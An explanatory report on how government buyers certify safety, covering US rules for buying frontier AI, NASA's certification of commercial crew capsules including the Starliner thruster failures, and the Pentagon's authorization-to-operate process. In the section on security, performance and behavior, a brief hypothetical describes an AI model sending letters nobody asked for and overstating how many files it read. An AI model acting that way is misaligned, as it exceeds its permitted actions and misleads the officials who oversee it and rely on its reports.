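# Safety certification when governments buy frontier AI services

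## What does a government buyer do when it certifies a product as safe?

In safety certification, a public agency finds, on stated evidence, that a product it wants to use meets the safety requirements it has set. NASA certifies the privately owned capsules that carry its astronauts through a procedure called human-rating. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which official documents now call the Department of War) has a procedure for software that ends in an authorization to operate, or ATO. Agencies now also buy frontier AI services, meaning access to the most capable general-purpose AI models, which usually run on the vendor's or a cloud company's computers.

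The General Services Administration (GSA) is the central purchasing agency for civilian agencies in the United States, and it negotiates contracts that other agencies can use. In late November 2026, its *Buy SI* web page (SI stands for "super intelligence") listed products from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Perplexity and xAI. Some came with a discount on usage, and three cost less than fifty cents per agency. At such prices, money is hardly the main difficulty. Someone still has to judge whether the product is safe enough for the work, and much of the evidence comes from the seller.

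### Buyers and regulators

A regulator sets rules for everyone who sells a product, while a buyer sets rules only for sellers who want its money. Suppose a town needs a school bus. The national road-safety regulator can keep a bus with weak brakes off every road in the country, but the town can only decline to buy it. The town can also ask for more than the law requires, such as a seat belt on every seat, and a manufacturer that finds this too expensive can sell its buses elsewhere.

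The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memos bind US agencies, kept to this distinction in its guidance on AI purchases. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) covers buying AI in general, and *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) covers the truthfulness and political neutrality of language models. Neither memo covers how agencies regulate AI outside government.

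In practice, regulating AI and buying it overlap. Rubenstein, writing on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, called the contrast between regulating AI and using it a false dichotomy in key respects, because the systems are biased, risky and opaque either way. The US government is also the world's largest buyer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR)* (2025), and a vendor that sells everyone the same product may find it cheaper to meet the government's terms for all its customers than to maintain two versions.

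A buyer also has a weakness that a regulator lacks, which is that it wants the product. The town needs its bus by September, and the people who judge the brakes may also have to explain to parents why there is no bus. The legal scholar Sanchez-Graells raises a different concern, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship: public buyers are badly placed to act as gatekeepers for AI. In that role, which Sanchez-Graells calls AI "regulation by contract", they must turn broad principles such as fairness and safety into workable contract terms.

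### From requirement to remedy

Purchasing regimes differ greatly in their paperwork, but the ones relevant here share seven steps. The school bus example illustrates all of them.

A town buying a bus begins with a *requirement* that can be tested, such as "Fully loaded, the bus stops from 30 miles an hour within 80 feet on a dry road," rather than "The bus shall be safe." The manufacturer supplies *evidence*, in this case a report on its own brake trials. The town then pays a mechanic with no stake in the sale to make an *independent check*. This whole process is verification, which means showing by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration that a product meets a requirement. The mechanic tests the brakes with sandbags on the seats, calculates from the drawings whether the roof would hold in a rollover, inspects the emergency exits to confirm they are in the right places, and has a ten-year-old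 open one as a demonstration.

The guidance on AI includes the same steps, but the requirement to check the developer's claims is weaker. In its memo on neutrality, OMB has agencies request a model card or similar document summarizing the model's training, the risks the developer identified and the model's test scores. To check this information, OMB tells agencies in its general memo to seek demonstrations and tests under realistic conditions "where practicable".

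The next step is a *decision by a named official*, which is easy to confuse with certification. Certification is the formal finding that the bus meets the town's list. The official's decision is authorization, the transport director's signed permission for this bus to carry children on these routes. The director has to consider what the list left out. For example, the brakes passed on a dry road, but the hill by the school ices over in January. The residual risk is the danger that remains even with good brakes, winter tires and a careful driver. By signing, the director accepts that risk on the town's behalf.

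Federal rules treat residual risk as a normal part of buying. The Department of Energy's *Part 1* (2025), a copy of the rewritten opening of the government's purchasing rulebook, includes the principle that trying to eliminate all risk costs the taxpayer too much. Only a contracting officer may sign or terminate a contract for the government, but at least at the Pentagon, a different person answers for the risk of running a system. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 39*, in force since February 2026, defines this "authorizing official" as a senior official or executive who can "formally assume responsibility" for running a system, provided that the risk is acceptable.

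(Purchasing law has another use for the word "certification", namely a statement in which the vendor vouches for itself. Under the rewritten text the rulebook may require such statements only as a federal statute allows, so an agency that wants a vendor to certify its own model as safe cannot take it for granted that it may ask.)

Suppose the bus arrives without belts in the last two rows because the factory ran out. The director can send it back or grant a *waiver*, which is a recorded decision to accept a product that misses a requirement. The record includes the reason and preferably a condition, such as keeping those rows empty until the belts come. Unlike an oversight, a waiver is a decision that a named person has approved. Under the Pentagon's cloud rules, for example, a contracting officer may award a cloud contract only to a provider that already holds a provisional security authorization,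 unless the department's chief information officer waives the requirement. For a private version that runs in government facilities, the provider can obtain the authorization as late as just before operational use.

Brakes wear, so the town needs *monitoring*, which consists of a yearly inspection and a form for drivers to report faults. With an AI service, replacement is a bigger problem than wear because the vendor can change the model without changing the contract. OMB therefore advises agencies to consider requiring fresh disclosures whenever a vendor adds AI features or components.

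The last step is the *remedy*. If the bus's brakes fail, the town can demand repairs, withhold payment or return the bus, but only if the contract made the stopping distance a condition of the sale. In its memo on neutrality, OMB says agencies should do the same for AI by naming the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. An agency that skips this step may find a product's faults but have no good way to act on them.

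### How a model reaches an agency

Agencies often buy AI models through another company and have no contract with the developer, much as a town might buy a bus from a dealer and have no contract with the manufacturer.

An agency can sign a contract directly with a model's developer. It can also order from GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a purchasing platform with contract terms already set. Agencies would otherwise usually spend months negotiating their own terms, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025). The developer of a product on the schedule may not be the seller. Under its OneGov program, GSA negotiates the price with the developer, and agencies then order through resellers that hold schedule contracts. On the *Buy SI* page, the instruction beside the offers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI is "Contact reseller".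 An earlier $1 offer of Anthropic's Claude, which expired in August 2026, was available only through one reseller's schedule contract, according to Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative* page. Agencies can also buy through cloud companies. The agreement that GSA announced with OpenAI in September 2026 lets agencies order directly, through resellers or in cloud marketplaces.

The Pentagon and some other agencies are authorized to use an "other transaction", which the Congressional Research Service defines as a nonprocurement contract for the research and development of prototypes. The general purchasing rules do not apply to it, so the two sides negotiate more of the terms.

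Governments acquire some AI without running a procurement for it. According to Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?*, city employees buy cheap tools with government purchasing cards, companies donate others, and vendors add AI features to software already under contract without telling the staff. In these cases, none of the seven steps happens unless someone notices the AI and insists on them.

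When an agency buys through a reseller, its legal claim is against the reseller. The agency can use flowdown terms, which the main contractor must also impose on its subcontractors, but the Congressional Research Service points out that the government cannot directly enforce these terms against a subcontractor. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) notes that the June draft of GSA's AI clause relied on flowdown to reach developers who may not be party to the main contract. The reseller may also not know how the model's safeguards work, and OMB concedes that what an agency can learn about a model through a third party depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

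The developer's terms of service can also pass through the supply chain to the agency. Under the standard clause that GSA (2026) uses for such supplier agreements, these terms bind the agency as end user, with large exceptions. The supplier may not suspend the service unilaterally unless the federal contract allows it, and a change that lowers the level of service takes effect only when both sides sign it. The agency can therefore have to follow the developer's usage rules without any promise from the developer about how the model behaves, unless someone added one to the agreement.

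### Who may write the terms

The authority to write those promises comes down through several layers of US law and policy.

| Instrument | Issuer | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress | Grants and limits the power to buy |
| Executive order | President | Directs agencies within the statutes |
| OMB memo | Office of Management and Budget | Instructs agencies on carrying out statutes and orders |
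| Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) | Pentagon, GSA and NASA jointly | Supplies common rules and standard clauses |
| Agency supplement | A single agency | Adds to the FAR and may not conflict with it, except as law allows |
| Class deviation | Agency head, usually with approval from the council that oversees the FAR | Departs from the regulations for a whole class of contracts |
| Contract | Contracting officer and vendor | Binds the vendor |

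The ranking is a little too neat, because a class deviation sits near the bottom but replaces regulatory text above it. The last row matters because the FAR applies only to agencies, and the contract's terms bind the vendor. Courts sometimes read a missing mandatory clause into a contract, and new rules generally apply only to contracts signed after they take effect, according to the Congressional Research Service. A presidential order to make AI models truthful therefore does not bind a developer until a contracting officer puts it into an agreement that the developer or its reseller signs. The order behind OMB's neutrality memo dates from July 2025. OMB issued the memo that December and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procedures.

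So much happens by deviation because it is faster than amending the FAR, which takes months to years and requires public notice and comment. Under the rewritten rules in the Department of Energy's copy, the FAR's council has five business days to decide on an agency's request for a class deviation, or 24 hours if the request is urgent, and the agency may go ahead if the council does not respond in time. An agency carrying out executive or statutory direction specific to it does not need the council's approval.

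The government has been rewriting the whole FAR by issuing deviations first and rules later. OMB (2026) announced the first of three packages of proposed rules in June, after agencies had been working under temporary deviations since the previous year. The second followed on September 18, and lawyers at the firm Wiley expected the last before the end of 2026 (*FAR Overhaul Rulemaking*, 2026). GSA has handled its own supplement the same way. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency's AI clause also came out as a deviation, and *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gives its effective date as October 19.

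This is an advantage for a technology that changes every few months, but such terms are also easy to remove. A deviation lasts until the agency rescinds it or moves it into the permanent regulations, and OMB's memo on neutrality expires two years after its issue unless the director extends it. A developer deciding whether to rebuild its testing program around a purchasing requirement would want to know what level of rule the requirement comes from.

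### Security, performance and behavior

"Safe" can mean several things in an AI contract, and evidence for one is poor evidence for another. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to summarize claimants' files and send routine letters. The office will want data security, meaning that outsiders cannot read the files and the vendor does not train its next model on them. It will want performance, which here means accurate summaries and letters that go to the right people. It will also care about behavior, meaning what the model does with the access it has. Even if the server is secure and the summaries it writes are accurate, the model might send letters nobody asked for, or report that it had read 400 files when it had read 300.

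Alignment, which concerns a model's behavior, is the degree to which the model pursues what its developers and legitimate users intend and stays within the limits they set. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The term covers both accuracy tests on sample files and staged situations in which the model could gain something by lying, so a vendor that promises "extensive evaluations" has not yet told the buyer which kind it ran. Because a school bus has no intentions, the nearest comparison for alignment is its driver, whom the town would interview, train and monitor.

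Security has the most established certification procedures. On its *Buy SI* page, GSA requires cloud providers to have authorization from FedRAMP, the federal program that reviews the security of cloud services, or be in the process of getting it. The page also directs agencies to their security teams about an authorization to operate (ATO). It recommends testing performance in a trial with a small group of users, but has no instruction on testing behavior. OMB's memo on neutrality does set behavioral terms. It requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty, and not slant their responses toward an ideology. Those terms apply to the text a model produces, so they would cover a partisan summary in the benefits office, but the memo has no requirement about the letters a model sends without permission.

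## How did NASA certify crew capsules that it did not own?

NASA owned the Space Shuttle and controlled its design, so if its engineers distrusted a valve, it could order a different one. To replace the Shuttle, which last flew in 2011, NASA decided to buy rides to the International Space Station from private companies, which would own their capsules and could sell seats to other customers. Under this Commercial Crew Program, SpaceX built the Crew Dragon capsule and Boeing built Starliner.

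In 2010, NASA policy required human-rating only for spacecraft that the agency developed itself. NASA defines a human-rated system as one that accommodates human needs, makes good use of human abilities, controls hazards with enough certainty to be safe for people, and can, as far as practical, bring the crew back from a dangerous situation. For designs it did not control, NASA had only a general duty to analyze the risk and decide on safety measures before putting its people in danger, according to *Commercial Crew Transportation System Certification Requirements for NASA Low Earth Orbit Missions* (2010), SpaceRef's copy of the opening of NASA's rules for private capsules. NASA met that duty with a new certification based on human-rating.

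NASA avoided the old name, "human-rating." *'Human-rating' document hits the Web with new name* (Clark, 2010) quotes a spokesperson as saying that people might think a human-rated capsule was safe to fly to the moon or Mars. The new certification covers one kind of trip, in which a capsule takes up to four people to the space station, stays docked for up to 210 days and brings them home, within 24 hours in an emergency. NASA takes no part in certifying SpaceX flights that take tourists elsewhere.

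NASA divided certification into four functions. Its officials had to establish that the requirements were right, verify that the system met them, consider any relevant flight experience, and accept the remaining risk. The program manager, who needed a working capsule, assembled the evidence into a package but could not certify the capsule alone. NASA's technical authorities (engineering, safety and medical officials outside the program's chain of command) had to endorse the package, and the director of the Johnson Space Center had to endorse the risk to the crew. The package then went to the agency's associate administrator for approval before the first crewed flight.

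### The 1100 series

Companies had been asking for a single set of standards to design to. The general document that Clark described was 39 pages long. NASA expanded it into a series numbered from 1100, whose requirements alone fill nearly 300 pages. Clark wrote of five planned documents, but the numbering in the later ones goes up to six.

| Number | Subject | Function |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | Crew transportation plan | Roles of NASA and the company, and the route to certification |
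| 1110 | Reference missions | The trips that the system has to make |
| 1120 | Technical management | Plans, analyses and reviews that NASA expects |
| 1130 | Requirements | What the system must do, and how the company proves it |
| 1140 | Technical standards | Criteria for judging a company's own engineering standards |
| 1150 | Operations | Standards for ground and flight operations |

NASA's *Crew Transportation Operations Standards* bases certification on most of these and on a separate document about how a capsule connects to the station. "System" here includes the capsule, the rocket, the launch site, mission control, crew training and recovery after landing.

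NASA's *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document* (2015) contains roughly 300 requirements, on subjects from the stability of the rocket to the drinking water. The crew must be able to reach a portable fire extinguisher within a minute. After landing, each person must have at least a liter of water for every eight hours until recovery. NASA added a rationale to most requirements after hearing from the industry. A company that knows why NASA wants something can look for another way to achieve it.

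For some requirements, a company had only to "meet the intent of" a NASA standard and could propose its own standard instead, for welding for example. NASA judged the proposal by the criteria in document 1140, which cover the rocket, the capsule and the ground systems, according to EverySpec, an online library of technical standards. Under NASA's *Crew Transportation Technical Management Processes* (2015), the NASA standard stayed in force until a program board approved the alternative. NASA then used the alternative to evaluate that company's system.

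Other requirements gave companies less discretion. The system had to survive at least one failure without a catastrophe. The systems that steer the capsule home had to survive two, or one if the backup worked differently from the original, since two identical valves may freeze for the same reason. Designers could not count the launch escape system or spare parts stowed in the cabin toward these requirements. The cabin walls cannot have a backup, so NASA exempted them if the company built in extra margin through a process NASA had approved.

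A company that could not meet a requirement could ask for a variance. The request had to give reasons and compare the risk with and without the variance. "Variance" is NASA's general term for what most buyers would call a waiver. NASA uses "waiver" only for temporary relief from a problem that nobody foresaw when it approved the system.

### What the company had to show

The company was responsible for the safety of its system and produced the evidence that it was safe. NASA specified the method of proof for each requirement. To show that the capsule could reach the station, the company simulated the trip many times, randomly varying the conditions and hardware. The results had to show, with at least 90% confidence, that the trip would succeed 99.73% of the time. To test the emergency lights, engineers cut the main power, timed how long the lights took to come on and measured their brightness.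 To test the breathing masks, people put them on and tried to talk to one another over the expected noise. Before engineers could test a part against a simulator instead of the real equipment, they had to show that the part would respond to both in the same way.

The central safety document was the hazard report. For example, if a thruster (a small engine that helps steer the capsule) could overheat and shut down, the report would list the possible causes of overheating and how likely and severe each was. It would also describe the controls, such as other thrusters that could take over or a limit on how long each thruster fires, and the tests that showed the controls worked. Each report had to make sense on its own, with its diagrams and data attached.

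A NASA board reviewed these reports in three phases as the design matured. Besides checking compliance, the board had to evaluate the risk that would remain after a company had met every requirement, and look for dangers that no requirement covered. The company also had to arrange for an independent team to check its software. This team chose what to examine and reported to management as well as to the programmers. NASA saw the team's findings and the company's responses at set intervals.

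NASA called its access to the company's work "insight". Its engineers read plans and test results and took part in discussions of risk, but the company owned the drawings and managed every change to them. If NASA's engineers doubted a valve, for example, they could not order a different one. NASA could, however, withhold approval and therefore payment.

The contracts gave NASA opportunities to certify the capsules. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, NASA planned a first phase that would give two to four companies up to $10 million each, over about 15 months, to develop the products needed for certification. Aerospace Manufacturing and Design reported that the second phase required at least one crewed test flight from each company, followed by two to six regular missions. The attachments to NASA's *Boeing Commercial Crew Transportation Capability Contract (CCtCap)* include acceptance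 criteria for each milestone and a payment schedule.

### One certification, many flight decisions

NASA fully certified a capsule only after its test flights, so the first astronauts flew on a capsule that NASA had not finished certifying. Before that flight, NASA and the company held a design certification review. They recorded exactly which hardware, software and production methods made up the system, the conditions in which it could fly, and how much of the verification was complete. The review supported an interim certification. At a separate review, they examined whether the test flight was ready. If the flight went well, two more reviews led to certification for regular missions.

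Each regular mission still needs its own approval. At the flight readiness review, NASA looks at changes to the design, manufacturing and testing, confirms that the flight is within the limits of the certification, and checks whether the company has dealt with faults from earlier flights. It then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for this mission. A large enough change requires the system to be recertified. NASA revised its plan for these decisions in 2021, and the revision history in the released version (NASA, 2022) includes readiness for the return trip among the changes.

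NASA certified a capsule design once. Before every flight, NASA then reviewed what the company had changed since the last one and whether it had fixed known problems.

### The loss-of-crew number

NASA also limited the calculated probability of what it calls loss of crew, an accident that kills or seriously injures a crew member. The limit changed more than once, and people have often quoted outdated versions.

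| Date | Whole mission of 210 days | Ascent and entry |
|---|---|---|
| December 2010 | 1 in 270 | 1 in 1,000 each |
| December 2011 | 1 in 270 | 1 in 500 each |
| March 2015 | 1 in 200, without help from the station | 1 in 500 combined |
| September 2017 | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The 2011 figures come from an interview with Ed Mango, the program's head, quoted in Boing Boing (2011). Mango said that NASA set separate limits for ascent and entry because it did not want a company to excel at one and skimp on the other. The whole-mission figure dropped to 1 in 270 mainly because micrometeorites and orbital debris could damage the heat shield unnoticed during the months at the station. But a capsule that used its full allowance on both ascent and entry would have a combined risk of about 1 in 250, which already exceeds the limit for the whole mission.

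In 2015, NASA combined the limits for ascent and entry into a single 1 in 500, the same total as the two limits of 1 in 1,000 from 2010. It also relaxed the limit for the whole mission to 1 in 200, but the company could no longer count precautions that the station provides, such as inspecting the docked capsule's heat shield. NASA said it wanted to measure how well the design itself stood up to debris. NASA's *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document* (2017) has the same limits, yet SpaceNews reported that the program's deputy manager, Lisa Colloredo, was still citing 1 in 270 that November. Both 1 in 200 and 1 in 270 can be right if inspections at the station remove about a quarter of the risk.

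Nobody could measure such a number by flying, because that would take hundreds of flights without a loss. Companies had to calculate it by probabilistic risk assessment, which the program's documents call probabilistic safety analysis. Analysts list the sequences of events that could kill the crew and estimate the probability of each step from test data, past flights and engineering judgment. They then multiply the probabilities along each sequence and add up the results.

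Suppose, using invented numbers, that a thruster fails on 1 mission in 20, that its backup then fails 1 time in 50, and that the crew cannot get home with what is left 1 time in 100. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 100,000, which the analysts would add to the figures for a fire, a torn parachute and every other sequence on the list. The weak point is the backup's failure rate. If the first thruster failed because its compartment was too hot, the backup sits in the same heat and may fail half the time. Even though both thrusters are as well made as before, the risk is then 1 in 4,000, or 25 times higher.

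Because the inputs are uncertain, the result is a range of possible values, and NASA set its limit on the mean of that range. A capsule can therefore miss the limit because analysts are unsure of its risk. If analysts think the true risk is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, the mean is about 1 in 182, so the capsule misses a limit of 1 in 200 even though it may well be five times safer than required.

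Some inputs were assumptions. If a fault left a capsule at the station unable to carry its crew home, another vehicle would have to fetch them. NASA had not finished planning such rescues in 2015, so it told companies to assume that between 97% and 99% of them would succeed, and to multiply that figure by the chance of a successful re-entry.

A capsule that just meets the limit, a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on each flight, has about a 20% chance of losing at least one crew in 60 flights. The chance that all 60 crews survive is (269/270)<sup>60</sup>, or about 0.80. NASA required each company to be able to fly twice a year, and at that rate 60 flights would take 30 years. The Shuttle's calculated risk was 1 in 90 by the end of its life, which gives about a 49% chance of at least one loss in 60 flights. Its actual record was worse, with two crews lost in 135 flights, though NASA made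 changes after each accident.

NASA's outside safety panel thought that neither company's capsule was likely to meet the limits, according to Aviation Week's *NASA Aiming for Safer Space Taxis With Analytical Risk Assessment*. The panel's members found debris the hardest part. Colloredo expected both companies to meet the requirement or come close, in which case NASA might accept a variance. The possibility of a variance made the limits a weak barrier, but they still affected the designs. SpaceNews reported that the companies had strengthened their heat protection and added parachute tests to improve their numbers, and the panel said the focus on worst cases had led to good design decisions at both companies.

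### Crew Dragon and Starliner

At the end of 2017, SpaceX planned to fly its crewed test in August 2018, and Boeing planned to fly its own that November. SpaceX flew in May 2020 and Boeing in June 2024.

NASA certified Crew Dragon in November 2020, just before its first regular mission. The capsule launched on its twelfth such mission in February 2026, and it has not lost a crew on any of them. This is a good record but weak evidence about the risk of losing a crew. If Crew Dragon were only as safe as the late Shuttle, with a 1 in 90 chance of loss per flight, it would still have had about an 87% chance of completing 12 flights without one.

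Starliner made its first flight in December 2019 without a crew. Its clock was wrong by about 11 hours, so the capsule fired its thrusters at the wrong time, burned too much propellant and could not reach the station. While it was still in orbit, engineers found and corrected a second software error, which could have made the capsule collide with its service module (the section with the main thrusters) after the two separated. Boeing had tested the software in segments instead of running the whole mission, and the launch segment ended before the clock error would have caused trouble.

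Uncrewed test flights are meant to find such errors, so in one sense the process worked, but the errors had still passed a year's worth of reviews and a separate software check on the ground. Calculating the loss-of-crew number does not help with this kind of mistake either. Analysts can include a general allowance for bad software, but the sequences they write down will not include a clock error that nobody knows about.

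The thrusters caused more lasting trouble. Some failed on Boeing's first uncrewed test flight, in 2019, and again on its second, in 2022. *We failed them*, in The Space Review, quotes Isaacman, who later became NASA's administrator, as saying that the investigations of those flights "often stopped short of the proximate or the direct cause." Tests before the 2019 flight had already shown that the thrusters might get hotter in flight than the temperatures for which they had been qualified (shown to work).

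NASA nevertheless accepted the risk for the crewed test. Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched on June 5, 2024, for a planned stay of eight to 14 days. As they approached the station, five thrusters failed, and Starliner could no longer move forward or fully control its direction. The team got four working again, and the capsule docked. The investigators later praised the decision to dock, because backing away or heading straight home could have been more dangerous. Five independent failures during a single approach would be very unlikely, so the thrusters probably had a common problem.

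NASA and Boeing then spent the summer firing the thrusters in orbit and running tests on the ground to find the cause, Aerospace America reported. In September, NASA brought Starliner back without its crew. On the way down, a thruster on the crew capsule itself failed, leaving a single thruster to control one direction of movement. The investigators wrote that any astronauts aboard would have died if that one had failed too. Wilmore and Williams came home on a Crew Dragon in March 2025.

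### What the investigation found

NASA published the investigation in February 2026 and declared the flight a Type A mishap, its most serious category. That category includes the losses of the Shuttles Challenger and Columbia, but also any accident that causes more than $2 million in damage. According to The Space Review's account of the 312-page report, the investigators drew on 66 interviews and named three root causes. Boeing had done too little systems engineering during the design, so the thrusters operated outside the conditions they were qualified for. NASA had taken a "hands-off approach" early in the program and did not learn enough about the capsule to accept it as a service. People in the program also wanted two successful providers, which led them to accept more risk.

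The certification process had identified the heat as a risk. Engineers had measured it in tests before the first flight, and NASA had listed it among the risks it accepted before the crewed one. The failure came at the step where an official decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The investigators concluded that NASA had made the decision without resolving the problem, "effectively mischaracterizing the severity and operational impact of the thermal risks". Officials need an accurate description of a risk before they can accept it, and a hazard report misdescribes the risk if it treats thruster failures as separate events when one cause can produce five of them.

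The second root cause was NASA's limited insight into the design. When a buyer does not own a design, how much it learns depends on how much information it requests and how many people it has to review it. NASA's documents gave it the right to review a great deal, but its early approach to the program led it to use that right too sparingly, and it could not easily make up for this once Boeing had built the thrusters.

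The burden of proof was also a problem. The 1100 series requires the company to produce evidence that the system is safe, but during the 2024 mission some of those involved felt NASA had to show that Starliner was unsafe. That is much harder to show about a fault nobody understands, and requiring it turns every gap in the data into an argument for going ahead. One interviewee said opposing the majority felt like "pushing a rock uphill". Technical teams complained that they had too little time to study the data.

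The schedule made this worse. For 41 months of the five years before the crewed test, the planned launch date was no more than six months away. A team that expects to launch within six months has a reason to put off any test that takes a year. Isaacman said NASA would stop setting "endless target launch dates".

### The second supplier

NASA had wanted two suppliers so that astronauts could fly on Starliner if Crew Dragon had a serious fault. That required Starliner to fly, and by 2024 the program's managers had waited years for it. Isaacman said that witnesses described a belief that the managers "could only succeed if Starliner launched". ClickOrlando (2026) reported that Isaacman also cited pressure to keep Boeing on board as a reason NASA did not declare a serious mishap right away. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the safety panel, said that an early declaration would have greatly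 improved the debate over bringing the crew home by making it clearer who had the authority to decide.

The two astronauts had another way home because NASA had a second supplier. Crew Dragon was already flying, so the agency could refuse to put them on Starliner if it accepted a delay of some months and a good deal of embarrassment. Without Crew Dragon, NASA would have had to choose between risking Starliner's thrusters and asking Russia for seats, and it had started the program partly to end its reliance on foreign transport.

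Having two suppliers made NASA more willing to launch on Starliner in June and more able to reject it in August, when the agency decided to bring the capsule back without its crew. Before the launch, refusing Starliner meant going without a second supplier, perhaps for years. Once the crew was at the station, refusing it meant using the supplier that worked. A buyer can refuse a product most easily when it already has another that does the job, and least easily when it is counting on the product to become its alternative.

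NASA has kept Boeing as a supplier, but Isaacman said that no crew would fly on its Starliner capsule until engineers understood and corrected the technical causes, the propulsion system was fully qualified, and NASA had carried out the appropriate recommendations, of which there are 61. He also defended having more than one way to reach orbit, a position that The Space Review noted was close to the attitude the investigators had criticized.

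NASA's contract with Boeing originally included six crewed missions. In late 2025, NASA changed it to one cargo flight followed by three crewed flights, with an option for two more. By September 2026, NASA was planning to use that option, according to Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026), but it did not expect to put astronauts on Starliner before 2028. Boeing has changed the service module to keep the thrusters cooler and will redesign their valves after the cargo flight. *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) gives January 2027 as the date for that flight, which will use the crew capsule that flew in 2019 and 2024. NASA will use the flight to check the changes, collect data for qualifying the system and identify the remaining risks.

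## How does the Pentagon decide that software may run on its networks?

An official approves software for the Pentagon's networks by signing an authorization to operate (ATO) at the end of a procedure called the Risk Management Framework. The framework came from NIST, the US standards agency, and the Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022) adapts it to the military. Whereas NASA reviews every flight of a capsule it has already certified, the Pentagon has tended to approve a piece of software once, often for three years, and to ask for new paperwork when the software changed in an important way.

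The procedure grew out of computer security, so it mainly deals with spies, intruders and breakdowns. A separate military standard, MIL-STD-882E, covers software that could injure people or destroy equipment through its own behavior. A military buyer of AI may need to apply both.

### Six steps to a signature

Suppose the supply office at an air base wants a frontier AI model to draft its memos. The model runs on a cloud company's computers, and the staff use it through a web page.

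After some preparation, such as assigning roles, the office *categorizes* the system. It rates as low, moderate or high the harm that would follow from each of three events: outsiders reading the data (a loss of confidentiality), someone improperly altering it (integrity) and the system going down (availability). The Software Engineering Institute (2023), a research center at Carnegie Mellon University, lists two standards for this step, one for federal systems in general and one for national security systems. The office might choose moderate for confidentiality and integrity but low for availability, since its staff can write memos without the system for a day.

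The ratings determine a starting list of controls, which are specific safeguards from a NIST catalog of more than a thousand. For example, one control locks an account after several wrong passwords, and another logs who did what. The office *selects* its controls by adding to or dropping from this list to suit the system, and it records its reasons. It then *implements* them with the vendor. The office can inherit many controls from the cloud company, which already guards its buildings and backs up data for all its customers, instead of building its own.

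Next, someone who did not build the system *assesses* the controls. The assessor might try to log in with the account of an employee who left in March, or ask to see the log from a particular afternoon. Controls that fail go into a plan with a deadline for each repair. The authorizing official reads the results and decides whether to *authorize* the system, authorize it with conditions, permit only testing, or refuse. After approval, the office *monitors* the system for new weaknesses and reports any changes.

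An official who grants an authorization to operate (ATO) formally accepts the risk that remains in the system (United States Cybersecurity Magazine, 2026). The official can approve a system with a dozen broken controls if the mission needs it and the repairs are on schedule, and can refuse a system that has every control in place.

The head of each military service or defense agency appoints its authorizing officials. Berman, writing about an earlier edition of the rules, noted that most of these organizations had one official for all their systems, while others, notably the Army, had several. An official responsible for all of an organization's systems cannot examine many of them closely and relies on what the assessors write.

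The official's incentives also differ from those at NASA, where the pressure before Starliner's crewed flight was to launch. An authorizing official has some reason to wait, because a break-in would happen on a system the official approved, while a delay hurts the office that wanted the software.

### Approvals before the approval

An AI service usually needs other approvals before it can get an ATO, and the names are easy to mix up.

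| Approval | What it covers | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP authorization | The security of a cloud service, for federal agencies in general | FedRAMP, a program within GSA |
| Provisional authorization | The same service at a given Pentagon impact level | Defense Information Systems Agency |
| ATO | A system in a particular organization's use | That organization's authorizing official |
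| Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) | The contractor's own networks | The contractor itself or an approved assessor |

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on September 8, covers software that vendors deliver as an online service. Such software needs a FedRAMP authorization, compliance with the Pentagon's security guide for cloud providers, and an authorization to operate (ATO).

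FedRAMP exists so that agencies do not each have to examine the same cloud service. An assessor checks the service against a standard list of controls, and agencies can reuse the resulting file. Since 2022, federal law has required agencies to presume that the file is adequate. Each agency still decides whether to use the service, because an air base may put more sensitive data into it than a parks office would.

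The Pentagon adds *impact levels*, which sort cloud services mainly by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Level 2 is for public and other low-risk information. Level 4 is for controlled unclassified information, such as export-controlled drawings, and level 5 is for more sensitive information of that kind and for unclassified national security systems. Level 6 is for information classified up to Secret. (The department merged levels 1 and 3 into adjacent levels.) A vendor may offer the same model in separate copies at several levels, but approval at level 2 does not allow an officer to enter Secret information.

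These levels are a poor guide to how much damage a model could do by its own actions. A model that only summarizes Secret files needs a level 6 service, while a model that can order fuel deliveries might need only level 4.

Within the military, officials can also accept each other's assessments, a practice the Pentagon calls reciprocity. This can save time, but the second official takes responsibility for a system that other people assessed for a different purpose. The September instruction is meant to make reciprocity easier by standardizing the evidence. The Pentagon's shared software platforms must produce machine-readable records of their security scans, of how they built each product and of every component in it (a software bill of materials). The records must also identify known weaknesses and residual risks. Authorizing officials are to accept this evidence instead of ordering another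 assessment.

For urgent projects, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that advises the Pentagon, recommended that officials consider reciprocity first, cut the list of controls to those that matter where the system will operate, and in some cases allow an "off-ramp" from the ATO decision.

### Certifying the contractor

Attackers who cannot breach the Pentagon's networks may find it easier to breach a supplier's. Contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information must therefore meet a NIST standard, SP 800-171, whose second revision contains 110 requirements for their own networks. For years, contractors mostly attested to their own compliance. In early 2020, the Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to make companies demonstrate their compliance to approved private assessors.

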